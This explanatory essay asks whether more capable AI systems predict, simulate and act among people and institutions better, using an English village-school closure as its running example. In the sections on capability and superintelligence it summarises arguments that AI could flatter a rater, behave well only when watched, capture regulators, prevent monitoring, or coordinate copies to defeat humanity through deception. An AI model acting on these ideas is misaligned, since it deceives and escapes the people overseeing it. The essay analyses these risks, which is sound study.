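# How AI systems model people and institutions, and whether greater capability improves the modelling

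## What it means for an AI system to model people and institutions

AI systems forecast how people will vote, fill in surveys in place of human respondents, and write, negotiate and work with others on someone's behalf. To do any of this, a system needs some representation of what people want, what they believe, and what they will do together under shared rules. Researchers disagree about whether that representation improves as AI systems become more capable in general.

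For example, a town council in England might have to decide whether to close a village primary school. The school is half empty, the council is short of money, and the parents are angry. The council's finance office wants the school closed, and asks an AI system what the councillors will do and how to proceed.

If the system represents councillors and parents as obstacles, the closure passes as long as there is little enough opposition, and the obvious advice is therefore to hold the consultation in August, when families are away. If the system represents them as adversaries, it treats everything they do as a move against the office. A councillor who asks for the bus costs must be looking for something to use against the office, a colleague who suggests merging the school with its neighbour must be trying to delay the closure, and the office should disclose as little as it can.

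Now suppose the system represents the councillors as office-holders who have a legal procedure to follow, voters to face and habits such as deferring to whoever represents the village. The councillor who asked for bus costs probably wants to know them, since she will have to defend her vote in public. The merger may be a compromise that a majority can accept. The August consultation is a mistake because it gives the parents grounds for a procedural complaint. Under the Department for Education's *Closing maintained schools* (2026), the statutory guidance for England, consultations should take place in term time wherever possible, and the decision-maker has to be satisfied that the process was fair and open.

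*Outcome Isn't Everything* (Gren and Leuschner, 2024) compares votes in the same small Swedish precincts before and after school closure proposals, across the elections of 2002 to 2018. The governing parties lost about one percentage point in the affected precinct whether the council closed the school or backed down after protests, which suggests that voters were punishing the intention behind the proposal. A system that models only obstacles would wrongly predict that backing down solves the electoral problem, because the thing people resisted has gone away. Votes can also move to parties with no part in the decision. In a Danish study of 315 school and 30 hospital closures, described by LSE (2023), right-wing populists gained about half a point after a local closure.

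The office-holder picture isn't enough to predict the effect of withdrawal, though. Gren and Leuschner began with two sensible but opposite hypotheses about that effect and needed the election data to choose between them. The richer picture can at least include voters' memories.

A system's *social model* is whatever in it lets it predict what people will believe, say or do, alone or together. A statistical regularity that yields good predictions counts, even without an explicit picture of anyone's mind. An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, roles and shared expectations that people follow and expect others to follow, such as a court, a market, a volunteer project or this council. An *adversary model* is a social model that represents people's aims as conflicting with the system's own. An *obstacle model* represents people as hindrances to get around, and leaves out the reasons, norms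 and allies that shape how they respond.

An adversary model is correct in a *zero-sum game* such as chess, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A chess program plays no worse for assuming that its opponent is an adversary. The school closure is different because the finance office, the councillors and the parents all want the village children taught somewhere.

### Rules and how people apply them

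Much of how an institution works is missing from its written rules. In England the Department for Education expects decision-makers to adopt a presumption against closing rural schools, but it allows closure where the case is "strong and clearly in the best interests of educational provision in the area". For an ordinary community school, the local authority judges what counts as strong, and it may also have proposed the closure and want the savings. An AI system that took the presumption literally would predict that a village school will survive, even where the authority has reason to close it.

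When weighing objections, decision-makers should give appropriate weight to the people most directly affected, especially parents, rather than simply count responses. Thirty letters from parents may therefore outweigh a petition with four hundred names from across the county, but there is no official formula for comparing them. To predict the decision, a system needs to know how this council has treated such letters before and who can challenge the result. For a community school, the guidance lists Church of England and Roman Catholic diocesan authorities as able to do so, but not parents. According to *School organisation*, the government's index page for these rules, the new guidance applies only from 1 September 2026, so a system has to extrapolate from practice under the old version.

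### Predicting, simulating and acting

The finance office could ask its system to forecast the vote. It could also ask the system to answer questions as a village parent would, so that officials can rehearse the public meeting, or have it write to the parents and negotiate with them. Predicting a result, simulating a person and acting among people are separate abilities, and a system may have one without the others, even though a person who has one usually has all three.

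A *synthetic respondent* is a language model that answers a survey as a person with a given profile, and a *digital twin* is a synthetic respondent that draws on data from one real person. *Simulation fidelity* is how closely the simulated answers or choices match those of the real people. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) set the demanding standard that the output should be usable as if it were behavioural data from human research subjects. They also suggest instructing a model to predict as an expert instead of playing the person, because training a model to please its users can make the people it plays too agreeable.

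The two instructions can produce very different results. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, put questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey, to three openly available language models. They asked each model either to write out what percentage of a group would choose each option or to answer as a typical member of the group. For the role-played answers, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option. The most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions. The written percentages were closer to the real spread of opinion, while the role-played answers were concentrated on one or two options. Neither method was clearly better at picking a group's most common answer. A system might therefore describe the village as divided but give nearly the same answer each time when asked to play a hundred different villagers.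 *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already named this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

Acting involves *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish a literal kind, predicting what others will do, from a functional kind, choosing well in response. In their simplest test, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so perfect play earns one point a round and random play averages zero. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97% of the time, but its score fell 0.97 points a round short of perfect play, about as bad as choosing at random. If it had played the winning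 reply to its own predictions, the shortfall would have been 0.05 points a round.

That model is old, but newer models show the same separation. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on household tasks in a simulated home, where each agent knows different things and can send only a limited number of messages. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63% of questions about what its partners knew but completed 7% of the tasks on an average attempt. No model completed any hard task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues generated these tasks largely from examples that current models had failed, which partly explains the low scores. On the standard tasks, Gemini-Pro did better at acting (39%) than at reporting beliefs (28%). The separation is usually called the "knowing-doing gap", including in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but that label suggests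 a gap in only one direction, and these results show gaps in both.

A language model can forecast well and still choose badly, because the forecast and the choice are separate outputs, and the model may not use its forecast when it makes the choice. Acting also changes the situation, since the parents will respond to whatever letter the system sends.

### Where a language model's social model comes from

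A large language model begins as a *base model*, which its developers have trained only to predict how a piece of text continues. Much of that text is about people, and predicting it well requires keeping track of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an example from a base model of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been quietly pursuing it too. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To produce this story, a model has to represent that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this.

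Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation*, accept that training text carries traces of how people reason, argue and hesitate. They doubt that reproducing those traces amounts to understanding, and expect the results to be brittle when the wording changes. A social model can also come from *self-play*, in which a system learns by playing against or alongside copies of itself, so the only others it learns about at first are its own copies.

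*Post-training* is the later stage of training, in which developers turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model by rewarding some responses and discouraging others. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, among the many the base model can already simulate. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, leaves open whether this will stay true as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

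Post-training can make a language model worse at simulating the range of opinion in a population. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared the spread of simulated survey answers with the spread among real respondents in twelve countries, where a ratio of 1 is a perfect match. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22, so its answers were somewhat too varied. After the first stage of post-training, the ratio was 0.59, and accuracy had risen by only 0.9 percentage points. The base model's errors were larger on average, however. Still, anyone who wants to simulate a whole population, including its disagreements, has reason to be wary of assistant models, and many researchers use base models instead.

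*Capability* means general ability, as measured by broad benchmarks or by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) use both measures in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* They combine each model's results on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, reasoning and programming into one score, weighted to account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The definition leaves out social skill because including it would make it true by definition that more capable systems understand people better.

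### Measuring the match with real people

Suppose a survey asks the village whether the school should close, and 70% say no and 30% say yes. Three systems forecast the split.

| Forecast (no / yes) | Most common answer right? | Error in percentage points | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | Yes | 10 | 0.022 |
| 95 / 5 | Yes | 25 | 0.324 |
| 100 / 0 | Yes | 30 | Infinite |

The *error in percentage points* is the gap between the forecast share and the real one, and researchers average it over many questions. *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a predicted distribution of answers lies from the real one. It is calculated by multiplying each option's real share by the natural logarithm of the real share divided by the predicted share, then adding up the results. For the first forecast that is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. A perfect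 match would give zero. The second forecast has two and a half times the error of the first but fifteen times the KL divergence, because it nearly rules out an answer that three villagers in ten gave. If it had given that answer a share of zero, the divergence would be infinite.

*Accuracy* is the share of individual answers that a system gets exactly right, and it can be higher for a system that misrepresents the group. If 70% of villagers would answer "no", a system that answers "no" for everyone is right 70% of the time but leaves out the minority. A system that answers "no" for a random 70% of villagers and "yes" for the rest reproduces the split, but is right for only 58% of individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). On Ziaei's survey questions, always giving the most common answer scored 52.6%, and only one of eleven off-the-shelf models, GPT-4o, did at least as well, at 52.8%.

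*Correlation* runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether predictions rise and fall with the real values across many questions. Consistent exaggeration or understatement does not lower it. If the real shares on three questions are 30, 50 and 70%, and a system predicts 50, 60 and 70%, the correlation is 1 even though the average error is 10 percentage points.

Studies of how models improve with size often report *loss* instead, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the answer a person gave. Averaged over many people, loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends on how much their answers vary. Loss can fall for a long time while the model's top answer stays the same, so lower loss does not always mean higher accuracy.

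The main question is whether a more capable system also has a better social model for predicting people, simulating them and acting among them. One view is that it does, because the general learning that improves its other abilities also improves its understanding of people. Another is that social prediction has limits that intelligence does not remove. A third is that a system that treats people only as adversaries or obstacles will misjudge them, however capable it is.

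## The view that greater capability brings better social understanding

On this view, a system that gets better at predicting text, or at completing tasks that involve people, develops a more accurate social model without anyone teaching it about people separately.

### Predicting text by working out who wrote it

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from the fact that what people write depends on what they believe and want. A language model is given only the text, but inferring the author's beliefs and aims helps it predict the next words. Andreas claims that language models "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of authors' beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write.

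Andreas illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements on list A, another third believe those on list B, and the rest believe everything on both lists, even where the two contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by a single unnamed author. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles to predict how they continue.

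A short calculation shows why this training rewards attention to the author. Suppose the two lists are equally long and don't overlap, and an article opens with four statements from list A. A and B statements are equally common across the encyclopedia, so a model that ignored the author would give A a 50% chance of coming next. But this author can't be a B-believer, and someone drawing on both lists would open with four A statements only one time in sixteen. The odds are therefore 16 to 1 that the author believes only A, and the chance that the next statement comes from A is 33/34, or about 97%. If the next statement does come from A, a model that used this information would have a loss of 0.03 from guessing the list, compared with 0.69 for one that ignored the author.

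The network did learn to identify authors. A simple classifier could tell the author's type in new articles with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token (unit of text). If each statement is one token and the lists are as described above, no method could do better, because an author who believes both lists will occasionally produce five statements in a row from one of them. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A authors, 89% of its output fitted an A author.

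Real text is messier, but Andreas finds a similar pattern in an experiment by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017). They trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and on film reviews it separated good ratings from bad with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

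That network still made serious grammatical errors, and Andreas thinks a model almost certainly needs better grammar before it can represent finer intentions. Greater capability might therefore matter because, once a model has learned grammar and common facts, more of its remaining prediction error depends on who is writing and why.

Predicting people better can also make a model's answers less truthful. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), whose work Andreas discusses, wrote questions to which the most common answer on the internet is false. With an ordinary prompt, larger models gave more false answers than smaller ones, presumably because they were better at predicting what people write. Different prompts could make the same model write as quite different authors. Attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full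 of conspiracy theories lowered it below 20%.

Text contains what people chose to write, and a model can predict it well while missing what they go on to do. For example, a councillor who has already decided to vote against the closure might write to a colleague that it will probably pass. Andreas also acknowledges limits in the evidence, describing the representations found so far as narrow slices that are useful for specific tasks and noting that all the experiments used English.

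### Why a capable agent might correct a crude picture of people

Most goals depend on other people at some point, so an accurate model of people helps with almost any goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) makes a version of this argument about what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A system is strategically aware if its models of the world are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings. Carlsmith links this to a basic capacity to "understand what is going on" and interact with other agents. He expects developers to have reasons to build such systems because people want help with business, military and political aims.

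Usefulness alone doesn't make a social model accurate, however. The full argument runs as follows:

1. The system's success depends on what people do.
2. A crude social model leads to wrong predictions, and some plans fail because of them.
3. The system, or the process that trains it, gets feedback that reveals the mistake about people.
4. It has an incentive to use that feedback, because better predictions bring more reward or serve its goal.
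5. It can revise its representation of people.

If all five conditions hold, the social model should improve, and a more capable system should improve it faster. But a system can be excellent at mathematics or code without meeting all five.

Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, hardly involve people. Even in tasks that do, a system may succeed without understanding people well. Carlsmith himself warns that people have often been wrong to argue that an AI system will need an ability because humans use it for the same task. He writes that the self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it.

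Feedback is much easier to get for code. If a program fails its tests, the system finds out within seconds and can try again a thousand times. The finance office waits months for a vote and then sees one result. If the councillors reject the closure, the cause might be the August consultation, the bus costs or something unrelated, and nobody can rerun the meeting to find out.

The incentive can also be missing. Suppose the office rewards its system whenever a closure passes. A system with an obstacle model could get several closures passed and earn the full reward, because its score doesn't count the votes that the governing parties lose at the next election. Similarly, a coding system rewarded only for passing tests has no incentive to learn whether the people who maintain the program can read its code.

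Many language models have trouble revising their understanding of people because their parameters stay fixed after training. A system can keep and consult notes about a councillor, but a mistake about her won't change its parameters unless developers retrain it. Retraining may not fix the mistake either. Andreas points out that systems which infer hidden causes from unlabelled data often settle on the wrong ones. A system may also fail to use an accurate model it already has, as Riemer and colleagues found with rock-paper-scissors.

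The argument is most convincing for the training of AI assistants, which involves feedback, incentive and revision. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, describes how this could work in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* A human judge rates a system's answers, and the ratings are used to change the system. The system could learn to answer honestly and accurately, or it could learn to understand the judge and give whatever answer the judge will think correct. Both rules score equally well when the judge is right, but the second scores better when the judge is wrong, so a system that models the judge's psychological flaws earns higher ratings in the long run. Karnofsky assumes here that developers take no specific countermeasures.

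Developers have commercial reasons to train systems in this direction. *Risks from AI persuasion* calls persuasion a "natural, profitable, easy-to-train-for" use of AI. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, note that developers already train language models to produce specific psychological reactions in users. Still, a system learns from ratings how a person reacts to an answer shortly after reading it, which may not help much in predicting how the same person will vote on a school closure next spring.

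### Social skill and superintelligence

A sufficiently capable system might gather the missing feedback itself, by looking for evidence about people and running its own experiments, and then redesign the parts of itself that were doing badly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument about systems that greatly exceed human performance in almost every domain of interest. *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 6* (2020), a reader's summary, quotes his claim that all intellectual abilities are within such a system's "indirect reach", since it can develop new skills, including empathy and political acumen, as it needs them.

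Social manipulation is one of six "superpowers" that Bostrom discusses, alongside strategizing, hacking and others. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the chapter, a system that was good at AI research could use that skill to build social skills it lacked. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, so being more persuasive than any one person would not qualify.

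Critics dispute the inference from general intelligence to these particular abilities. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that human intelligence is a collection of skills, some of them mostly unrelated, so strength in one need not bring strength in another. This is a good reason to doubt that a system with mathematical skill will automatically have social skill. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's claim that a system could use its research ability to build the missing skill, although the system would still need data about people to do so.

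The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence raises a different problem in *machine learning futures 6* (2016). People think much faster than they can communicate, whereas computers can share results about as fast as they compute them. Lawrence argues that if human emotional intelligence developed because of this limit on communication, it may be impossible to emulate without building in the same limit. He may be right, but a system doesn't have to share people's emotional intelligence to predict them, and language models learn from text that people wrote under this limit.

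Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whose review Grace quotes, questions whether more intelligence would bring more power. Bostrom compares the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but not correspondingly more power over the world.

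### Out-planning institutions

Bostrom's claim matters most for institutions, which can often do what none of their members could do alone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky recaps the idea that a superintelligence could make better plans than humans could imagine, and would avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop. To do that, it would need to know how governments, companies and police forces respond to threats, as well as how individuals think.

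Carlsmith says a system might get around institutions by lobbying, capturing regulators, preventing certain kinds of monitoring, or spreading mistrust so that organisations stop sharing information. But he says that outperforming the best individual workers doesn't imply outperforming the best human collectives, especially when those collectives have good technology, including AI systems of their own. Gaining new abilities can take data and trial and error, both of which may come slowly in the real world, and a system planning to capture a regulator would have few chances to practise.

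Karnofsky's own argument avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't require superintelligence. He supposes that developers build one system able to do roughly any intellectual task a person could do remotely. He estimates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. He thinks the copies could defeat humanity if they coordinated against it.

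However, this argument is about numbers and coordination, so it gives little support to the idea that social understanding keeps improving with capability. Copies with only ordinary human insight into people might overwhelm an institution the way a large law firm wears down a small one. They would still need a workable social model, because Karnofsky expects them to recruit human allies through genuine promises as well as threats and deception, and a model that treats people as obstacles would prepare them poorly for that.

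### Understanding people without caring about them

The view is only that more capable systems will predict people well, not that they will wish people well. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand a victim very well. The view is therefore compatible with Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* summarizes as the idea that cognitive abilities are largely independent of a system's final goals and do not determine them.

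Carlsmith expects sophisticated systems to understand what behaviour their testers are looking for, even if the systems' objectives give them no other reason to behave that way. More capable systems should also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power humans would detect. So if bad behaviour becomes rarer as systems become more capable, it could mean that their goals have improved or that they have learned when people are watching.

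### Fluency and prediction on new cases

A common objection is that language models can sound as if they understand people without doing so. Andreas gives an example from a 2022 version of GPT-3. When asked to continue a story whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, the model wrote that she had always made grilled cheese when the narrator was a child. Each sentence is fluent, but no author with coherent beliefs would have written the passage.

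Tests on unseen cases can help distinguish a working social model from fluency, because a system that has only memorized what people usually say should do badly when something important changes. In one of Andreas's examples, the same model correctly had a physicist predict that a bowling ball and a leaf would fall at the same rate in a vacuum, and had someone new to the demonstration expect the ball to land first. However, replacing the usual feather with a leaf is a small change, and a few chosen samples are weak evidence.

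Experiments that alter a model's internal state are more informative. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) edited language models' representations of beakers in laboratory instructions, changing a full beaker to empty or the reverse. When the edit marked a beaker as empty, the models never gave an instruction to pour it out, so the representation clearly had some effect on their output. Andreas accepts that someone might still explain such predictions by patterns of wording alone. The experiment also involved only beakers, which are much simpler than councillors.

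For the school closure, a tester could tell the system that the councillor who asked about bus costs is standing down before the next election, and see whether its forecast changes. Changing only her name should not change the forecast. The tester would then need to compare forecasts with real votes, preferably ones held after the system's training ended, since its training data may include the results of earlier ones. If the forecasts are accurate, the system has a useful social model.

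### What the view predicts

If this view is right, more capable systems should predict people more accurately, in new cases as well as familiar ones. They should also rely less on crude pictures of people and, for example, be less likely to mistake an ordinary question for an attack.

The arguments for this view predict different patterns of improvement. If social understanding comes mostly from text prediction, base models should improve steadily with scale, especially at predicting people who write a lot, which scaling studies can check. If it comes mostly from feedback, systems should become good at persuading someone in a conversation well before they become good at council politics, and trials with real people can provide evidence on this. Bostrom's argument is harder to test because it concerns systems that could build their own social skills, so slow progress before such systems exist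 would not refute it.

Suppose a new system is far better than its predecessor at mathematics but no better at forecasting council votes. That would count against the argument from text prediction, unless the votes were too unpredictable for any system to do better. It would count less against the instrumental argument if neither system had learned how its earlier forecasts turned out.

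## The view that social prediction has limits intelligence does not remove

A council vote might be hard to forecast for reasons unrelated to the forecaster's intelligence. Much of what a forecaster would need to know is never written down. Some outcomes depend on accidents that happen after the forecast is made, and people may change their plans when they hear the forecast. Each of these reasons supports a separate argument, and the three arguments are not equally strong.

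### Knowledge that people don't write down

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central planner could have all the facts needed to run an economy, because they exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the minds of separate people. Much of this is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about temporary opportunities.

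Hayek thought that such knowledge couldn't reach a planner as statistics either, because statisticians have to group different things together to count them. In the county's figures, the village school is a half-full building with a certain cost per pupil. The head teacher may know that two families with young children are about to move in, and that one councillor owes another a favour. A language model trained on everything ever published about English councils could predict that councillors sometimes owe each other favours, but it would have no information about this one, and neither would a more capable model trained on the same text.

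Some practical skill is hard to put into words, unlike the knowledge of Hayek's shipper, who could describe the empty hold if asked. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott called this skill *metis* and argued that official systems depend on it without recognizing it. When Parisian taxi drivers wanted to protest, they followed every rule in the traffic code, and traffic jammed. Traffic normally flowed because drivers knew when to ignore the code, so a prediction of the city's traffic based on the code alone would be badly wrong.

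AI systems are better placed than Hayek's planner, since they can read a thousand letters from parents without first turning them into a table. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks whether living in a society teaches people things, such as habits they copy from one another, that they couldn't learn from the internet. She thinks AI systems could probably learn these things too, if people gave them the same opportunities. Hayek himself allowed that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind to have all the information. The obstacle is therefore access to the information. A more intelligent system might ask the head teacher better questions, but it would still depend on her willingness to answer them.

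A forecaster also needs less knowledge than a planner. In Hayek's best-known example, tin becomes scarce and its price rises, so buyers use less of it without knowing what caused the shortage. A system that forecasts tin purchases can also use the price, without knowing what each buyer knows. Hayek observed that statistical totals are much more stable than the details behind them, so his argument gives more reason to doubt forecasts about one shipper or one school than about a whole country.

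### The Fragile Families Challenge

Even very detailed records may not be enough to predict what happens to a particular person. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested this by inviting other researchers to compete at predicting the same outcomes. They used data from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned the children, their parents and their teachers, and had visited the children's homes.

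The teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit (perseverance), whether the household had been evicted or had experienced material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams trained their models on the outcomes for half the families, and the organizers kept back the outcomes for the other half for scoring. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions, and many used machine learning.

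The organizers scored each entry by its R², calculated on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error ÷ the total squared error from predicting the training average for everyone)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, these scores overstate how much the typical error shrinks. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average (the square root of 0.8 is about 0.89), and with an R² of 0.05 it is about 2.5% smaller.

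Salganik and colleagues also built a simple baseline with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this baseline, and many were worse. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth.

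All 160 teams learned from the same few thousand families, so their results could reflect a shared difficulty in learning from that data rather than a limit on what anyone could predict. The organizers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy, and they warn that other outcomes and other data may be more predictable. The scores for different outcomes are also hard to compare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that eviction occurred in only 6% of the training cases, against 21% for layoffs, so similar R² values needn't mean that the two are equally hard to predict.

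### What the algorithms missed

To find out why the predictions had failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

In a group of children who look identical in the data, half might go on to have a grade average of 2.0 and half an average of 4.0. The best possible prediction for each child is 3.0, which is wrong by one grade point every time, so the squared error is 1, the *irreducible error*. A model that predicts 3.5 is wrong by 1.5 for half the children and by 0.5 for the rest, so its average squared error is 1.25. The extra 0.25 is the *learning error*, which comes from getting the group's average wrong.

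The case of a boy whom Lundberg and colleagues call Charles shows how irreducible error can arise. The best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15, but he reported 1.75. He attended school online, and during the term those grades covered he had moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. A survey of Charles at age nine could not have included these events because they happened later.

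In other cases the information existed but the survey didn't capture it. A girl called Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The survey couldn't distinguish her answer from that of any other child who chose the same option. Her predicted grade average was 2.71, but her actual average was 1.25.

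Greater capability can reduce learning error, perhaps a lot, but it can't reduce irreducible error without more data about each person. A system that had talked to Hennessey, for example, might have predicted her grades much better. However, extra variables make learning harder. If all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no questions, there would have been 2^12,942 possible combinations of answers, vastly more than the number of people who have ever lived. Lundberg and colleagues didn't find any short list of extra questions that they think would have greatly improved the predictions.

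Language models might get around part of this problem because they have knowledge about people from outside the survey and can use what people say in their own words. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that models using essays by people born in Britain in 1958 roughly matched or outperformed genetic data or expert assessment at predicting these outcomes. This is some evidence that text contains information that ordinary survey variables miss. But it comes from one generation in one country, and education may be easier to predict than eviction. Other long-running surveys, such as Americans' Changing Lives, allow similar tests with newer systems.

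The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who co-authored the Challenge paper, and Sayash Kapoor make a broader claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

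The Challenge supports this only indirectly. An election result adds up millions of choices and usually follows months of polling, so it may be much easier to predict than a child's grades. Forecasting tournaments are a more direct test. The claim about persuasion is also narrower than it may seem. A system that changed parents' opinions about school closures wouldn't refute it, because parents can change their opinions without giving anything up.

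### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose the local newspaper reports an AI system's forecast that the school will close. Parents who had planned to stay at home might protest at the council meeting, which would make closure less likely. Or they might move their children to another school, which would make it more likely. This effect of a forecast on what it predicts is called *reflexivity*.

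Policies based on predictions have the same problem. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past behaviour can break down once a government relies on them, because people adjust their expectations (the Lucas critique). For example, the finance office might notice that consultations held in August attract few objections. If the council then holds all its consultations in August, parents will learn to check the notices before they go on holiday.

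A small example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that people are less inclined to vote when they expect a high turnout, because they think their own vote will matter less:

turnout = 0.8 − 0.5 × published forecast

Suppose 80% of people would vote if nobody published a forecast, and publishing one lowers turnout by half the forecast figure. If a forecaster publishes 80%, turnout will be 40%. For the forecast to come true, the published figure *f* must satisfy *f* = 0.8 − 0.5*f*, which gives *f* ≈ 0.53. If the forecaster publishes 53%, about 53% of people vote.

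The forecaster could find a forecast that comes true without knowing the formula, by publishing the last turnout as the next forecast. Starting from a forecast of 0.8, the turnouts would be 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, with the error halving each time. But this works only if people don't react too strongly to the forecast. If turnout were 1.25 minus 1.5 times the forecast, a forecast of 0.5 would still come true, but starting at 0.6 would give turnouts of 0.35, 0.725 and 0.1625, each further from 0.5.

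The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because public predictions can defeat themselves. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes how Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, responded in 1954 by using fixed-point theorems to prove that predictions can influence outcomes and still match them. For example, turnout can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so if it changes smoothly as the forecast changes, at least one forecast must equal the turnout it produces.

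If people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes, there may be no forecast that proves correct. In Perdomo's example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is above 50%, so every forecast is wrong. A forecaster can still be right on average by switching at random between 50% and a number just above it. But these forecasts are useless for telling when the event will happen, because they are always close to 50%.

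Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues had given this kind of problem a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Perdomo's later paper proves that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even without prior information about how people react. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many trials. This answers Morgenstern, but the proof assumes that people keep reacting to forecasts in the same way, and parents who have learned to distrust the forecaster may react differently next time. Small errors also require many trials, and a council closing its only village school provides just one.

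Reflexivity can also make a forecaster look better than it is. In Perdomo's example, someone who always gives the event a probability of zero will be right 99% of the time, because the forecast makes the event rare. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites a similar case from finance, studied by the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo. The Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. If millions of people follow an AI system's forecasts, the accuracy of those forecasts may partly reflect the system's influence rather than its understanding of people.

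### Diminishing returns in politics

The political commentator Richard Hanania argues in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* that extra intelligence may bring little extra political power. He is responding to Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system that tries to turn everything into paperclips. The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.

Hanania thinks intelligence stops helping when a problem is too easy or too hard. Once someone understands that 5 × 5 = 25, being cleverer doesn't help them understand it better. He expects a person with an IQ of 120 to be more sensible than one with an IQ of 80 about how the United States could bring democracy to China, but he isn't sure that 160 would be better than 120. He says he has low confidence in the essay and is a novice on AI.

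His more substantial point is that a simulation of politics could be wrong in ways that only the real world would reveal. A chess program, by contrast, can learn by playing itself because the simulated game is the same as the real one. Politics also gets complicated quickly as more people become involved. Three guests at a party form three pairs, while six form fifteen.

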